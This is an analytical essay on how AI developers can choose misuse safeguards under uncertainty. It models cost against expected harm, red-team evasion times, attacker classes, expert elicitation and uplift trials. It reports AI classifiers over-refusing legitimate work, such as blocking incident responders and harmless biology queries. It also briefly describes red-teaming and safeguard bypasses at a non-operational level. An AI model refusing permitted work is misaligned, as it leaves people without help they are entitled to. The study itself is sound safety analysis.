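# Choosing AI safeguards when attackers' resources are uncertain and harm grows nonlinearly

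## The decision a developer faces

Safeguards against misuse are measures that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes to make it harder for people to cause harm with it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will explain chemistry, write software and plan projects for almost anyone, and a few of the people who ask want to build a weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. Developers respond by training their models to refuse some requests, screening conversations with separate programs, closing accounts, checking customers' identities and withholding certain models from the public. They could do more of each, but more protection costs more and leads to more refusals of legitimate requests, so a developer has to decide how much is enough.

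A developer has to choose safeguards without knowing how much time, money and skill attackers can spend, or how much the model helps them. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a standard method. For each possible safeguard, the developer adds its cost to the harm that would still get through, averages that total over everything uncertain, and then picks the safeguard with the lowest average. Engineers choose the height of a sea wall in much the same way. The averaging needs care because a few attackers may have far more resources than the rest, and harm may grow faster than the size of an attack.

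### Safeguards and what they cost

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an inventory from an industry body of AI developers, sorts the measures in use into five kinds. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering the training data or erasing the knowledge afterwards. It can train the model to decline certain requests. It can monitor traffic with classifiers, smaller programs that label requests or answers as harmful or harmless, and block or report what they catch. It can control access through identity checks, staged release or special terms for vetted customers. It can also help others defend themselves, for instance by supporting better screening of DNA orders. Such help reduces the damage from an attack but does not make the model harder to misuse.

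Each kind of safeguard has drawbacks. Filtering biology out of the training data weakens a model for vaccine research too, and the model may still infer the missing knowledge from what remains. Refusal training can make a model refuse ordinary medical questions. Classifiers use computing power and slow down answers. Human reviewers may be harder to fool, but they are slow and read users' private conversations.

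Computing power is the easiest of these costs to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early test of such screening on Anthropic's Claude models, the classifiers added 23.7% to the computation that the model itself needed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, achieved partly by running two classifiers in series. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and screens all traffic, so that the large one needs to screen only the tenth or so that the small one flags. Together they use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute that the large one would need to screen everything. More savings came from classifiers that reuse computations the model already performs. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how developers screen traffic, gives Anthropic's estimate of the overhead as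 roughly 1% of compute. OpenAI has used more in some launches, with safety reasoning taking as much as 16% of total compute, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*.

The burden of refused requests is harder to estimate. The 2025 classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the later system flagged 0.05% of traffic. On a service with ten million conversations a day, those rates would mean 38,000 and 5,000 interruptions a day, respectively. Both systems covered a narrow range of topics, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry much more broadly, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they fired in somewhat less than 5% of sessions. Blocked requests went to a weaker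 model, which is less disruptive than a refusal. Many of them were requests that Anthropic expected to be harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin", which the company blocks so that fewer harmful requests get through.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a safety margin wide enough to block almost all biology queries. It did so because misuse could be catastrophic and because the alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. Anthropic judged the delay worse than the refusals. In the month before launch, it had also doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which presumably slowed their previous work. An update in August cut the biology blocks by about 85%, but professional drug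 development was still blocked.

Some customers leave when safeguards block legitimate work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems and tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the work, because a log full of attack commands looks the same whoever submits it. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run), on its own machines. The makers of OpenCode, a coding tool, were also blocked during an attack that October and later joined an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders a less restricted model, according to SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* quotes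 a security consultant who says refusals are pushing him towards his own hardware and other models. A developer cannot tell from these anecdotes how many customers it would lose at a given strictness. The rules around a safeguard can also drive people away. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that some independent evaluators withheld their test questions as a result.

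### Two unknowns

Anthropic said it was blocking much more biology than before because it had grown concerned about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. These reasons correspond to the two unknowns in the calculation. Attacker resources are the time, money and skill an attacker can use, and model capability is how much the system adds to what the attacker could do without it.

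Uncertainty about attackers is harder to reduce than ordinary measurement noise. The increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points amounted to only 19 conversations out of 5,000, but Anthropic could sample 500,000 conversations and shrink the sampling error by a factor of ten. Developers have no comparable sample of attackers, who differ enormously. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers a lone novice with less than $30,000 to spend, while Anthropic also worries about states that probably run biological weapons programmes. Attacks that do great harm are also rare, so there is little record from which to estimate how often they happen or who carries them out. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) described the July intrusion as apparently among the first real-world attacks by autonomous AI agents.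 Hugging Face later linked it to OpenAI's own agents, according to SBS News, so even that case provides little evidence about human attackers.

The record is also thin because developers often cannot tell an attacker from a customer, even afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of several researchers whose biology work looked suspicious and who had disguised their location and purpose. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the company never established whether they meant harm. Developers cannot count such a case as either an attack or a mistaken ban.

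Uncertainty about capability is different because everyone who gets past the safeguard uses the same model. If the developer has underestimated by half how much the model helps, that error affects every attack and doesn't average out over many attackers. Developers do misjudge capability, or at least discover it late. For example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable 5, outperformed specialised protein models on a gene-therapy task it had not explicitly trained them for.

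### The sum to minimise

Let s stand for the strength of the safeguard. The objective is

J(s) = C(s) + expected harm when the safeguard has strength s,

and the developer wants the s that makes J(s) smallest. Written out a little further, it is

J(s) = C(s) + a × E[h(V)].

The strength s can be the number of days of effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguard. A single number is a simplification, since an identity check may stop a novice but barely hinder a government, but it lets the developer order its options from no protection to not releasing the model. C(s) covers all the costs just described: computing power, staff, delay, refused requests and lost customers. To add these costs to harm, the developer must put everything in one unit, usually money. That means assigning a monetary value to a refused medical question, which counts as a cost, and to a death, which counts as a harm.

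In the second term, a is the number of attacks that people attempt in a year. V is the severity of one attempt, measured by its physical effects, such as the number of systems disabled or people infected. A failed attempt has severity zero. V depends on s, the attacker's resources and the model's capability. The harm function h converts severity into harm, and E means "the expected value of".

A distribution is a list of possible values and how likely each one is. Suppose a developer faces five equally likely attackers, who can spend 1, 2, 4, 13 and 180 days. The median is the middle value, 4 days. The mean is the total divided by the number of attackers, 200 / 5 = 40 days. The mean is ten times the median because one attacker can spend 180 days, while the other four can spend 13 or fewer. When attackers' resources are this uneven, a safeguard that suits the typical attacker may do badly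 on average.

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an attacker succeeds if he has more days than the safeguard takes to defeat, and that a success does $100 million of harm. A 15-day safeguard stops everyone except the attacker with 180 days, so the expected harm of one attempt is 1/5 × $100 million = $20 million. Each attempt does either no harm or $100 million of harm, and $20 million is the average over a very large number of attempts. If there is one attempt a year and each day of strength costs $1 million a year, four possible safeguards compare as follows.

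| Strength s (days) | Cost C(s) | Attackers who get past | Expected harm | J(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 of 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 of 5 | 20 | 35 |
| 200 | 200 | none | 0 | 200 |

The 15-day safeguard is the best choice even though it leaves a one-in-five chance of a successful attack each year, because stopping the last attacker would cost 185 more and prevent an expected harm of 20.

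The table gives every successful attack the same harm, but severity usually varies, so the shape of the harm function h matters. A function is convex when each additional unit adds more than the one before. For example, if h(v) = v², where v is the number of hospitals whose computers an attack disables, then attacks on 1, 2, 3 and 4 hospitals do harm of 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the successive hospitals add 1, 3, 5 and 7. Harm might grow this way because one disabled hospital can send its patients to its neighbours, but the fourth may find them closed too. If two attacks are equally likely, one on two hospitals and one on four, their harms of 4 and 16 average 10. An attack of average size, on three hospitals, does harm of 9. The two figures would be equal if harm were proportional to severity.

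Clymer and colleagues write the second term in a form that a developer could fill in:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers invest, p(t) is the chance that an attacker who invests time t succeeds, and D is the expected damage of a success. As in the table, the integral weights each attacker's chance of success by how common such attackers are. A stronger safeguard lowers p(t) because attackers have less time left for the attack after getting past it. Developers pay testers to try to get past the safeguard to estimate how much time this takes. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the harm that would have happened without the AI system, which leaves the uplift, the harm the system is responsible for. The subtraction lowers the total but doesn't change the best s, because harm without the system is the same at every safeguard strength.

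Their model uses the same damage per successful attack, D, for every safeguard, which is a weakness. A stronger safeguard stops the poorly equipped attackers first. If the remaining attackers also do more damage when they succeed, D should rise with safeguard strength, s, and a fixed D will make strong safeguards look better than they are.

### Who pays, and whether any risk has a price

J(s) adds up costs and harms regardless of who bears them. The developer pays for the computing power and loses the customers, while most of the harm falls on people who have never used its product. If the developer in the table counts only a tenth of the harm, the part that reaches it through lawsuits and lost reputation, its private totals become 10, 9, 17 and 200, and it chooses 5 days instead of 15. If it counts only a twentieth, the totals become 5, 7, 16 and 200, and it chooses no safeguard.

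Governments can make a developer bear some of the harm its models cause. In June 2026, after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. A company that expects such orders has a selfish reason to spend more on protection. But the penalty was imprecise. According to Anthropic, weaker models already on sale could find the same software flaws, and if that is right, the company's losses had little to do with any harm.

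Strict safeguards can also harm outsiders. The people whose data sat on Hugging Face's servers had no say in how strictly any AI company screened its traffic, yet that screening hampered the team trying to protect them. A developer that ignores this kind of harm will make its safeguards too strong, the opposite of the error above. For attacks that could kill many people, though, the harm to outsiders from weak safeguards is presumably much larger than the harm from strict ones.

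One objection to the sum itself is that it allows any risk if removing that risk costs enough. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that sets a threshold T for expected harm and does not deploy a system whose estimated risk exceeds it, however useful the system may be. In the table, a threshold of 25 changes nothing, because the 15-day safeguard already meets it. A threshold of 10 rules out every option except the 200-day safeguard, so the developer must pay the extra 185 or keep the model off the market.

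Whether that is excessive depends on what one thinks the victims are owed. The expected harm of 20 is a one-in-five chance of 100, imposed on people who were never asked, and many would say that a company's savings do not justify imposing it. But somebody has to choose T, and it is hard to see how they could choose it sensibly without considering the cost of meeting it. The Frontier Model Forum's account of practice tends to support this view, since in it the acceptability of the remaining risk depends, among other things, on the deployment and "the broader risk landscape". Clymer and colleagues also worry that developers who are unsure of their estimates will tend to estimate too high, and that if their estimates are far too high, the limit will forbid systems that were never dangerous.

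## Estimating what attackers can spend and what the model adds

To use the formula a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, a developer has to estimate its four parts. Clymer and colleagues propose relying on experts for most of them and directly measuring one further quantity, the time it takes to get past the safeguards.

### From paid testers to an estimate of risk

Specialists write a set of harmful requests that covers the help an attacker would need. The developer pays testers (a red team) to get the protected model to answer them. Each answer receives a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Fitting a trend through these curves and extending it beyond the end of the test gives E(r), the time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. E(r) has a distribution because some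 testers are faster than others.

Account bans need separate treatment, because testers who keep losing their accounts spend little time on the other safeguards. The developer tells testers when the system would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks again. Some ways a criminal might do this are illegal, so the testers cannot try them and experts have to estimate how long those would take.

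If the testers are worse than the attackers, the safeguard will look stronger than it is. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than the average novice attacker and at least as well funded. The testers should earn a bonus for getting past the safeguard and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains when the model passes.

E(r) measures only delay. To turn delay into risk, the developer needs three more functions, all based at least partly on expert judgement. One is f(t), the distribution of time that attackers invest. The others are p_none(t), the chance of success after t days without the AI system, and p_pre(t), the chance with an unprotected version of it. The developer also needs Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker would make per day if nothing stopped him. The chance of success against the protected system, p_post, then follows from

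p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

An attacker who needs r answers would get them from an unprotected model in r/Q days. With safeguards he gets them E(r) days later, and his chance of success at that point is the same. The safeguards therefore stretch the curve of his chance of success over time along the time axis.

In the following invented example, evasion takes as long as the work itself, so an attacker with 80 days gets 40 days' work done.

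| Days invested | Share of attackers | Chance without AI | Chance with unprotected AI | Chance with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 40 | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 80 | 15% | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| 160 | 5% | 8% | 30% | 12% |
| Weighted average | | 1.15% | 5.8% | 1.95% |

The 20-day attacker's chance of success drops to zero because he gets only ten days' work done, and Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. With ten attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, expected harm is $11.5 million a year without the AI system, $58 million with the unprotected system and $19.5 million with the protected one. The protected system's uplift is therefore 19.5 − 11.5 = $8 million a year, and the safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than the $38.5 million a year it saves.

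The published formula for risk without the AI system has a misprint, with p_pre under the integral instead of p_none. Taken literally, the formula would put the uplift in this example at $19.5 million − $58 million = −$38.5 million, which would mean that releasing a protected model prevents attacks.

The shifting rule can also understate an attacker's chance of success. If evasion took three times as long as the work, the rule would give an attacker with 160 days only 40 days of work and a 5% chance of success, although he has an 8% chance without the AI system. He would stop using the system, so the developer should replace p_post with p_none wherever p_post is lower.

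The model averages over the time attackers invest, but it represents damage as a single number, D, so whoever supplies D must already have averaged over severity. Using the harm of an average-sized attack instead of the average harm would repeat the mistake in the hospital example, where the two were 9 and 10 respectively. D = $100 million could also mean either that every successful attack costs that much or that one in a hundred costs $10 billion and the rest cost nothing.

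Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can err on the safe side in each case. The two that matter most for choosing a safeguard are that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that the AI system affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. The model therefore leaves out people who would never have tried without the system, as well as any help that makes a successful attack larger. Both omissions understate the danger of the unprotected system, and therefore the value of safeguards.

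They also assume that attempts are independent. This assumption would not affect the average if each attacker's chance of success stayed the same, but that chance changes when somebody publishes a way past the safeguard and E(r) falls for everyone at once. Partly for this reason, the developer in their example keeps testing after release and allows itself a month to respond.

The other three assumptions are that an attack takes at least two weeks, that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests a day. These assumptions matter less for slow, laborious attacks. But if a few answers are enough to do great harm, the developer learns little from timing many requests, and Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for such threats. They describe their approach as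 a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

### When no tester gets through

Testers sometimes fail to get past the safeguards, which leaves the developer with no curve to extend. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding a reliable way past the safeguards costs $58 for the weakest of four leading models and more than $14,000 for the two strongest. The $58 is a measured cost because the testers succeeded, but the $14,000 is only a lower bound because they had found no reliable way past the safeguards by that point. The true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million.

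Even the bound holds only for attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. FAR.AI reports that skilled people found about ten times as many ways past the safeguards for some models. Also, $14,000 is less than half of what a novice may have under the definition Clymer and colleagues use, so the result doesn't rule out even a poorly funded attacker.

Such evidence can be weak. Suppose 20 testers work for 15 days each, 300 days in total, and none succeeds. If successes arrive at a constant rate of λ per day, the chance of seeing none in 300 days is e^(−300λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 0.01. At 95% confidence, the developer can therefore rule out only rates above about one success per 100 days of work. An attacker with 180 days, like the best-equipped of the five in the earlier example, could still have up to a 1 − e^(−1.8), or 83%, chance of success.

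The developer would need about 5,100 days of failed attempts to bring that 83% down to 10%. The constant rate is also a guess. Attackers who learn as they go will do better in the later months than the testers did in their first two weeks. Only long tests can provide evidence about these attackers, even if short tests by many people add up to the same number of days.

### Sorting attackers into classes

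The distribution f(t) depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices. The $30,000 limit is part of their definition of a novice, and they cite no data for it. They estimate the time a novice will invest from experts' judgement.

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, produced a broader classification for a different problem, the theft of model weights (the files that make up a trained model). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies its five categories of "operational capacity" to cyberattacks in general and describes them roughly as follows.

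| Category | Who could mount the operation |
|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | One to three people with about $10,000 |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals with several months, up to $1 million and existing attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | A leading institution with strong cyber capabilities |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top-priority operations |

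The budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. But attackers with more money don't always have more skill. The novice with nearly $30,000 has more money than an OC2 team and possibly less skill than an OC1 amateur, so it is unclear which category he belongs in.

RAND classifies operations, and the same attacker may mount a cheap one against one target and an expensive one against another. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey gives the example of a company that is number 400 on a powerful state's list of targets, which needs much weaker defences than a company at the top. A developer therefore has to estimate both how much money attackers have and how much they would want to misuse its particular model.

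Such classes are based largely on known cases, which are a biased sample. Jeffrey, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, argues that most attacks by states are never detected, because most of the targets in leaked records of the US National Security Agency have never appeared in public reports. So the top categories rest on a small fraction of what happened. The known cases also show that attackers with small budgets can achieve a lot. Lapsus$, a hacking group that he describes as not far from a group of teenagers, broke into Nvidia by deceiving people, without advanced tools, and took the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees.

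Ordinary crime leaves more records, but Murray and colleagues found that those records were poor too. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. One security company's figures implied an average ransom about four times as high as another's.

### Turning opinions into distributions

When records are this thin, experts have to fill the gaps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure for asking them, and the cyber study applies it to nine kinds of attack. Both come largely from the same team at SaferAI, a nonprofit. They calculate expected annual harm as

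number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The first two factors together make up *a* in the earlier formula. One of the nine scenarios is ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until it pays) used by OC3 groups against small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues estimate that before AI, 10 groups each made 200 attacks per year, 6.4% of the attacks succeeded and each success cost about $0.8 million, for a total of $102 million a year. They checked this against criminals' incomes. Each group would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, or $210,000 for each of ten members before costs, which seems plausible.

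They then asked experts how AI would change each factor. The experts read descriptions of tasks from benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and estimated each factor assuming that a given task was the hardest a model could reliably solve. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their answers as a group, then estimated again. Each expert had to produce 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty.

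A computer program fits a distribution to each expert's answers. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the distribution's mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are the lower and upper limits and m is the most likely value. If an expert thinks 10 groups is most likely but the number could be as low as 5 or as high as 60, the mean is (5 + 40 + 60)/6 = 17.5. The mean is well above the expert's best guess because the upper limit is much further from that guess than the lower limit is.

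A Monte Carlo simulation combines the factors over many thousands of rounds. In each round, the program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. The products form a distribution of annual harm, and their average is an estimate of expected annual harm.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time preserves the relationship between that expert's estimates. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with a 5% chance of success each, and another expects 50 attackers with a 20% chance. Their forecasts are 0.5 and 10 successful attacks, which average 5.25. Averaging the inputs first gives 30 attackers with a 12.5% chance, or 3.75 successful attacks. The result is lower because averaging the inputs ignores that the expert who expects more attackers also expects them to succeed more often.

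The same kind of link may exist in the world, since more people will presumably try an attack that usually works. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit it. They also think their totals are probably too low where rare disasters contribute much of the harm, because they asked experts about averages rather than extremes.

### What the cyber models found

Modeled expected harm was higher in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, fraud by deceptive email. Expected harm rose further in most scenarios when attackers had a hypothetical AI that could solve every benchmark task. Skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than unskilled ones, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase in every scenario.

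These results depend heavily on simulated experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 human specialists, but nine took part, and they assessed only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the humans expected an increase in total harm more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

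Expected harm appeared to fall in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead or slow down attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than those used for the world without AI. Trimming a long upper tail lowers the mean even when the typical estimate stays the same, so part of the drop probably comes from the method. A developer looking only at the averages might conclude that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

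For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates with the AI of late 2025 had the following ranges.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 4 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28m | $0.70m | $1.84m | 7 |
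| Total harm per year, with ransoms | $9m | $103m | $1,750m | 200 |

The total varies by a factor of 200 between the two percentiles. The range would be about 30,000-fold if every input were at its highest or lowest value at once, but draws are seldom extreme in every input. The human experts' range was wider than the 200-fold range, and their distribution was so lopsided that more than three-quarters of their simulated years had less harm than the mean.

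The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the size of the damage, and their estimates spread further apart as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware gangs, because the hard part of joining one is earning trust and paying a deposit. Others expected newcomers to work alone, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom.

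An expert who is far from the group's view has reason to be less certain. Murray and colleagues tested whether such experts gave wider ranges, using a correlation that would be 1 if they always did and 0 if there were no relationship. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some of the outliers were as confident as everyone else. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. With nine experts, a couple of odd answers can noticeably shift the average. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the study's exact numbers yet.

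The cyber models also leave out safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get past them. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker obtains full access to the model. Using the same factor for every attacker would be too crude for choosing s, because a safeguard that stops nearly all OC1 amateurs may hardly slow an OC5 state. The evasion times that Clymer and colleagues measure would work better if testers produced a separate curve for each class of attacker.

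### Testing the model's help in a laboratory

Capability is easier to test than attackers' resources, since a developer can give people the model and see what they achieve. Comparing their results with those of a group working without the model is the most direct way to estimate the gap between p_pre and p_none. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory biology tasks, either with or without help from language models. Of those with help, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without.

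If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. By a standard approximation, numbers this small are compatible with the models either cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would be without them or nearly tripling it.

The individual tasks provide more data because more people completed them. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

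Suppose the same factor applied to the chance of completing an attack. In the invented example above, expected harm without AI was $11.5 million a year. The central estimate, a factor of 1.4, would add $4.6 million. The top of the interval, 2.62, would add $18.6 million, and a factor of 0.74 would mean that the AI prevented $3 million of harm. A safeguard costing $10 million a year would therefore cost more than the harm it could prevent at the central estimate, but might be well worth buying at the top of the interval.

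A trial ten times as large would narrow the interval to about a third of its width on a logarithmic scale. But trials take months, and this one used models from mid-2025. As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. Those models are much more capable, so this trial's result probably understates what a novice could gain now. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks over uplift studies partly because a trial describes only the models it used, whereas anyone can run a benchmark on a new model within days. However, experts must then guess what a benchmark score means for a real attack. Because of this uncertainty, some developers treat a model as dangerous until they can show that it isn't.

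The trial also tested only novices. A state laboratory may gain less from a model because it already employs experts, or more because it has the equipment to use what the model suggests. The developer can't recruit a hostile state's scientists for a randomised trial, so it must rely on expert opinion for these attackers.

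## Why the best safeguard for a typical attacker can be the wrong one

With so little to go on, a developer may prefer to picture one typical attacker and build the cheapest safeguard that stops them. Economists often do something similar, estimating an unknown quantity and then taking the action that would be best if the estimate were accurate. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls this as-if optimisation, or plug-in decision making, so we can call the developer's safeguard the plug-in choice. Manski thinks the practice has some appeal when the underlying model is correct and less when it may not be. But the plug-in choice can be a bad one even when the estimate is perfect, because a developer who knows exactly what the median attacker can spend still has to deal with the half of attackers who can spend more.

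### A safeguard that stops everyone up to a point

Let R be an attacker's resources in days, L the harm of a successful attack and c the yearly cost of a day of strength. As in the example with five attackers, there is one attempt a year, and an attacker succeeds if he has more days than the safeguard's strength s. The expected cost is

J(s) = c s + L P(R > s),

where P(R > s) is the probability that the attacker has more than s days. This stopping model is cruder than that of Clymer and colleagues, because getting past the safeguard uses up none of the attacker's time. Like theirs, it gives every successful attacker the same harm, and it also ignores the possibility that attackers react to the safeguard. What it offers in return is an answer that anyone can check by hand.

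Suppose the developer assumes that the attacker has exactly r days. A safeguard weaker than r wastes money, and one stronger than r is stronger than necessary. The developer therefore chooses between r days of strength, which costs c r, and no safeguard, which leads to a loss of L. The plug-in choice is s = r if c r is less than L, and s = 0 otherwise.

The developer who minimises expected cost thinks about one more day of strength at a time. The extra day costs c. It stops the attackers whose resources lie between s and s + 1 days, and their share is roughly f(s), the density of R at s, so it saves about L f(s) in expected harm. More strength is worth buying as long as the saving exceeds the cost, which means that the best s satisfies

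c = L f(s).

In this example, attackers' resources R follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 days and a log standard deviation of 1, which means the logarithm of R follows a bell curve. About two-thirds of attackers have between 3.7 and 27 days. The upper tail is long, with one attacker in a hundred having more than 102 days, and the mean is 10 × e^0.5 = 16.5 days. Each day of safeguard strength costs $0.1 million a year, and a successful attack does $100 million of harm.

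| Strength s (days) | Cost of safeguard ($m) | Chance that the attacker gets through | Expected cost J(s) ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 10 (the median) | 1.0 | 50% | 51 |
| 16.5 (the mean) | 1.6 | 31% | 32.5 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 14% | 16.6 |
| 66 | 6.6 | 2.9% | 9.6 |
| 200 | 20.0 | 0.1% | 20.1 |

The best strength is about 66 days. If x is the logarithm of s/10, the condition c = L f(s) becomes x² + 2x = 7.37. One solution is x = 1.89, which gives s = 10 × e^1.89, or about 66. The other solution, about a fifth of a day, is worse than the strengths just above and below it. Hardly any attackers have less than five hours to spend, so the first few hours of protection cost money and stop almost nobody.

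At 10 days, one more day of protection would stop about 4% of attackers. That day would cost $0.1 million and prevent about $4 million of expected harm, forty times its cost, but the developer who planned for the median attacker stopped at 10 days.

The median is a bad guide even without a long upper tail. If the log standard deviation were only 0.1, two-thirds of attackers would have between 9 and 11 days. The best strength would be 14 days, at an expected cost of $1.4 million. The plug-in choice of 10 days would have an expected cost of $51 million, because it would let half of attackers through. An attacker with just one day more than expected would do the full $100 million of damage.

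The best safeguard strength at first rises with uncertainty about attackers' resources, from 35 days at a log standard deviation of 0.5 to 66 days at 1 and 102 days at 2. At 3 it is slightly lower, at 99 days, because so many attackers are then out of reach that trying to stop them is no longer worth it. The plug-in choice for the median attacker is 10 days in all of these cases. It is still 10 days if a successful attack does $1 billion of harm instead of $100 million, although the best strength is then 135 days.

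### When the best safeguard is weaker than the typical attacker

Uncertainty calls for more protection only while protection is cheap compared with the harm. The next table varies the cost of a day of strength, with the same attackers and the same $100 million of harm.

| Cost per day ($m) | Best strength (days) | Lowest expected cost ($m) | Planning for the median ($m) | Planning for the mean ($m) |
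|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 9.6 | 51.0 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 26 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 47.3 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 113.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 100.0 | 130.0 | 100.0 |

If each day of safeguard strength costs $5 million, as it might for a safeguard that blocks a lot of legitimate work, the best strength is 7.7 days, which is less time than the median attacker has. A developer that plans for the median attacker spends $50 million to cut expected harm from $100 million to $50 million, so its total expected loss is the same as with no safeguard. A developer that plans for the mean does worse than with no safeguard.

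At $8 million a day, the developer should buy nothing. A developer that plans for the median attacker still buys 10 days, because it assumes every attacker has 10 days and so thinks $80 million will certainly prevent $100 million of harm. On average, it prevents only half of that harm. A developer that plans for the mean attacker correctly buys nothing, because stopping an attacker with 16.5 days would cost $132 million, but the other rows show that it is right only by luck.

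The switch comes at about $4 million a day, where the best strength equals the median of 10 days. Above about $5.2 million a day, the best strength drops to zero. A developer that plans for the median keeps buying 10 days of protection until the price reaches $10 million a day, so between about $5.2 million and $10 million it pays more for protection than it is worth.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2000) gives an example in this direction from military procurement. The US Navy was about to spend tens of millions of dollars on better defences for its ships because foreign weapons had improved. A $250,000 simulation, which tested the defences under many possible conditions, indicated that the existing system was good enough. The account comes from the company that ran the simulation, so it deserves some caution, but averaging over many cases does not inherently favour the stronger defence.

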